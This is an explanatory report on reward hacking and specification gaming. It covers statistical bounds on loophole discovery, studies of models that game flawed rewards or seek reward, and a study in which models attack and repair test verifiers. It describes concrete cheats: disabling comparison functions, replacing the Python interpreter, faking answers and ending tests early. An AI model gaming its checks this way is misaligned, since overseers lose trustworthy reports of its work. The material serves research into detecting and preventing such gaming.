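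A longer search draws more behaviors from the same distribution, so statistics can help bound its chance of finding a loophole. If 300 independent runs find no loophole, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of runs would find one. That gives little protection against a learner with 10,000 attempts, which would find a loophole about ten times even at a rate of 0.1 percent. To be 95 percent confident that this learner has at most a 5 percent chance of finding a loophole, the engineer would need about 584,000 runs without one, or 58 times the learner's number of attempts.

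A stronger optimizer samples behaviors from a different distribution than a weaker one. It may start with a loophole that the weaker optimizer would reach once in a billion runs, so the weaker optimizer's failures put no upper bound on the stronger one's success rate. A larger action space also adds new behaviors to Sat(φ), so a search on a robot without an arm provides no evidence about a robot with one.

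Exhaustive search is an exception. A solver can check every policy in the four-state model of the cleaning robot, and if none exploits a loophole, no optimizer can find one in that model, however strong. But the result covers only the actions the model includes.

### Sudden onset

Gaming can start abruptly even when a robot improves gradually. Suppose covering the lens works with probability c instead of always. A robot that first tries to cover its lens, then scrubs if that fails, satisfies φ with probability c + (1 − c) × 0.9 = 0.9 + 0.1c. Scrubbing at both steps satisfies φ with probability 0.99, so trying to cover the lens first becomes the better policy once c passes 0.9.

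If the arm's accuracy improves from 89 to 91 percent, the best possible score on φ rises only from 0.99 to 0.991, but if the robot waits after covering its lens, the share of clean floors falls from 99 to about 8 percent. An engineer who trained a learner with the less accurate arm would have seen it clean the floor without covering the lens.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found thresholds of this kind in trained agents in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained models of different sizes on each reward and measured performance on the intended objective. With five of the nine rewards, larger models did worse on that objective, and in four of those cases the change was sudden.

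In one traffic task, the goal was short commutes, but the reward was the average speed of the cars. Small models let their car merge onto the highway, which briefly slowed the traffic. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway kept their speed, but the passengers in the stopped car never reached their destination.

The precision of an agent's actions mattered as well as model size. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agents choose their acceleration more precisely, the flawed reward stayed about the same while the true objective got worse, so someone watching only the reward would have had no warning. Stronger optimization was sometimes harmless. In the Atari game, larger models rewarded for surviving without shooting flew better and earned more points, as the researchers wanted.

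*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that optimizing an imperfect reward past a critical point often lowers the true reward in a wide range of environments. Pan and colleagues warn that extrapolating visible trends won't catch every case.

### How a habit spreads during training

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how such behavior grows within a single training run. It uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success. Here, reward takes the place of reproductive success. In a simple simulated policy, traits that correlated with reward became more common even though the reward function did not include them.

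A simplified case shows why the growth can look sudden. Suppose 0.1 percent of a learner's attempts use a loophole, and each update doubles the odds of such an attempt. After five updates the share is about 3 percent, and an engineer who reads 20 attempts has roughly an even chance of seeing none that use the loophole. After ten updates the share is about 50 percent. Loophole use grew similarly in the small model described earlier, which learned to replace its own tests.

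*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and collaborators, 2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on different training pipelines and models. The aim is to find interventions that remove the cause of an unwanted trait.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesizes that reinforcement learning drives models toward seeking reward, because working out what the grader rewards helps a model score well under almost any reward function. If so, a gamer trained on a single draft may be a poor substitute for a model trained on thousands of tasks. The researchers tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They taught each checkpoint that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later checkpoints sided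 more with the grader. But when *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3, the effect did not appear, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce it.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, also distinguishes seeking reward from gaming a specification. The boat that circled for points gamed its reward without any concept of a reward. A reward-seeking model may notice that it could cheat on its tests but decide not to because it thinks another grader would probably catch the cheating. Its clean record would then depend on what it believes about the graders, and a later model that knows there is no other grader might cheat.

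### Repairs by a weaker model, attacks by stronger ones

In an October 2026 study, Zeng and colleagues tested whether verifiers repaired by a weaker model hold up against stronger ones. They had GPT-5.6 Luna attack and repair the verifiers of 102 Terminal Bench tasks, then froze the verifiers and had three stronger models attack them.

The method extends the June 2026 hacker-fixer loop, with Luna reading the verifier and attacking each patched version. It ends after 15 iterations, or earlier if Luna's attacks stop working.

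Before the loop starts, a program isolates the verifier. It runs the reference solution in a disposable container and lists the files the solution changes. From then on, it copies only the listed files from the agent's workspace into a separate sandbox, where the verifier runs, so an agent can no longer tamper with the verifier directly. The fixer can later change the list as part of a repair.

Each patch must meet three conditions. A reviewer rejects it if it weakens the checks or changes what counts as finishing the task. Every stored honest solution must still pass. A new solver, without access to the reference solution or the verifier, must also complete the task.

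The last gate catches mistakes that the stored solutions miss. In a task to build an image classifier, all 11 stored solutions passed after a patch, but the new solver's program failed because it needed a file that was no longer on the list. The fixer added the file back to the list and kept its new checks.

The table gives the share of attempts in which each stronger model cheated successfully, with three attempts per task.

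| Attacker | Access to verifier's code | Original | After isolation | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% |

Honest work was largely unaffected. Each model's success rate on the real tasks stayed within about two percentage points of its original level.

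The fall from 69.9 to 12.1 percent for Opus shows that a weaker model's repairs can stop most attacks by a stronger one that gets three attempts and can't see the checks. But when Opus could read the repaired verifiers, it succeeded in 63.1 percent of attempts and at least once on 71.6 percent of tasks, so most of the verifiers still had a loophole that the blind attacks usually missed.

If a new draft will be used for a one-time evaluation with hidden tests, 12.1 percent is the better estimate. A learner that trains against the verifier gets far more feedback, so its success rate could be much higher.

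On KernelBench, where a different model made the repairs, the gap was wider. Opus failed in every blind attempt on the 53 repaired tasks but succeeded in 81.1 percent of attempts when it could read the verifier.

The repairs looked most effective when Opus was given known exploits. With descriptions of eight published exploits, Opus succeeded in 95.4 percent of attempts on the original Terminal Bench tasks but only 5.2 percent after the repairs, which is lower than its rate without the descriptions. Most of these exploits replace a program that the verifier runs, such as the Python interpreter. Isolation blocks this, so the descriptions probably led Opus to waste attempts.

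### Repeated repair and one-time repair

Zeng and colleagues also tried a cheaper method. Luna collected up to 15 successful attacks on the isolated verifier, and the fixer then made a single repair. The table compares the results for Opus.

| Version of the verifier | Blind attacks | Attacks with access to the code | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
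| One repair, with gates | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, without gates | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Loop, 2 iterations | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Loop, 5 iterations | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| Loop, 10 iterations | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| Loop, 15 iterations | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

A task to fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy shows what repeated attacks add. The hacker disabled a NumPy comparison function that the tests relied on. The fixer wrote its own function, and the hacker overwrote that too, so the fixer moved the checks into the main test code. The hacker later made up answers or ended the tests early, which led to further repairs. The one-time repair still relied on the NumPy function. With access to the code, Opus beat that version in all three attempts and the loop's final version in none.

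The loop cost about $1.45 per task in recorded model use and the one-time repair about $0.24, so some of the loop's advantage may come from the extra spending.

Later iterations of the loop also helped less. Opus's success rate with access to the code fell by 19 points in the first two iterations and by only 4 in the last five. Even if progress slowed no further, reaching zero would take about 80 more iterations. The blind rate hardly changed after the fifth iteration.

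Luna needed access to the verifier for the repairs to be effective. When Luna attacked without that access, Opus later succeeded in 91.2 percent of attempts with access to the code, so the repairs had achieved little beyond isolation. Removing all three gates lowered the attack rate to 57.5 percent, but only 71.2 percent of honest attempts then passed.

### The rising cost of each discovery

Two statistical tools can extend the results of a search beyond its budget, provided that the method of search stays the same. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied what happens when a fuzzer gets more machines. If each input has probability p_i of revealing bug i, the expected number of bugs after n inputs is

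S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n].

Suppose a specification has a series of loopholes that a gamer finds with probability 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on in each run. On average, the gamer finds 2.7 different loopholes in 1,000 runs and 3.7 in 10,000, so each further loophole takes ten times as many runs.

The fuzzers behaved similarly on almost 300 programs. With 512 machines, a fuzzer would need less than a minute to repeat what one machine finds in nearly six hours. But finding more bugs in the same time requires exponentially more machines. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million for a month and finds five. After Google fixes those, an attacker with 250 million machines and the same fuzzer would find at most five more.

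This is reassuring if the attacker uses the designer's own gamer, since both would need a lot of effort to find the next loophole. It also means retesting a repaired draft for old loopholes takes little effort.

The rule depends on strong assumptions. Böhme and Falk simulated millions of machines by rescaling the times in recorded runs, as if machines could share discoveries instantly, so a real search would need more computing power than they estimated. The trend can also change without warning. For the program libxml2, coverage followed one straight line, rose unexpectedly and then followed another.

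More importantly, a better optimizer changes the probabilities p_i. If it finds a loophole once in 100 runs and a weaker gamer finds it once in a million, the weaker gamer needs 10,000 times as many runs, on average, to find it. The weaker gamer's discovery curve doesn't show this difference.

### Forecasting rare behavior from the tail

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each test by estimating the probability that a query will make a model misbehave, even if the model has behaved well so far. It then uses the ten most dangerous queries in a small test to predict how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set would be.

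For a query with probability p, they calculate the score

ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores grow linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.034 percent chance of causing the behavior, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1.8 percent chance. If p is that chance, −log p is 8 for the first and 4 for the second, so it halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. The method therefore predicts 2 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1 for the worst in 100,000, or probabilities of 14 and 37 percent. A behavior that looks negligible in testing could become likely on at least one query in use.

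An engineer could use different office layouts as queries for a trained cleaning robot and estimate the chance that it covers its lens in each. If the robot's policy is stochastic, the engineer can sometimes calculate a small chance from its action probabilities, without waiting for the robot to cover its lens.

When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about harmful instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts did better than a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, and underestimated the risk less often. But a straight line fitted to only ten points is sensitive to chance, and a small test may not reach the part of the tail where the line applies. The largest extrapolation they tested was about a thousandfold.

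The method also assumes that the larger set comes from the same distribution and that nobody adapts their queries to the model's responses. A learner training on φ adapts constantly, so these forecasts suit a finished policy in use better than one still in training. Jones and colleagues point out that optimizing directly for bad behavior can instead find cases too rare ever to matter, or search in the wrong place and miss common ones.

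### Search compute against optimization pressure

Zeng and colleagues think developers can prepare for stronger models by spending more on search with the models they have. The attack rate against Opus fell at every checkpoint, although Luna never became more capable. In a related example from Jones and colleagues, a tester must choose between a cheap model and a better one that costs ten times as much per query. With equal numbers of queries, the better model produced the most dangerous one, but their forecast correctly favored the cheap model because it could try ten times as many for the same money.

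The designer also has advantages that a comparison of capabilities leaves out. Luna could read the verifier, which later attackers might not be able to do, and the designer can change the conditions attackers work under. Isolation, for example, blocked a family of attacks before Luna had searched for any.

The opposing argument is that patching will eventually fail as optimization pressure grows. As models take on longer tasks with more tools, they gain more ways to satisfy φ than anyone can list. Stronger optimizers explore more of these each year and keep finding gaps that earlier searches missed, so patching falls further behind if people have to write the patches.

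Using models to find and write the patches partly addresses this, because the defense then improves along with the attack. But it doesn't supply more information about intent. A gamer can query the verifier as often as it likes and learn from every reward, whereas the fixer and the judge depend on what people have said they want. A more capable judge can draw better conclusions from the same examples, but it can't settle some cases. For example, if an office manager has never considered whether a robot may cover its lens and scrub from a stored map, no amount of computing can determine whether the manager minds.

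People who accept this argument can still think patching is worthwhile for now. Many exploits break rules that any reasonable judge would recognize, so better use of existing information would stop them. Patching may also be far from the point where it fails.

The hardening results are compatible with both positions. Additional search by a weak model helps against a stronger one, but it helps less and less. The weaker and stronger models were available in the same year, and the attackers made only three attempts per task without training on the verifier. A harder test would be to train a learner on the repaired verifiers, or to attack them again with a model from a later generation.

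Zeng and colleagues suggest continuing to repair the verifier during training as the learner's attacks improve. The defense would then depend on how quickly the fixer can patch a new exploit, because the learner may learn to rely on the exploit before the patch is ready.
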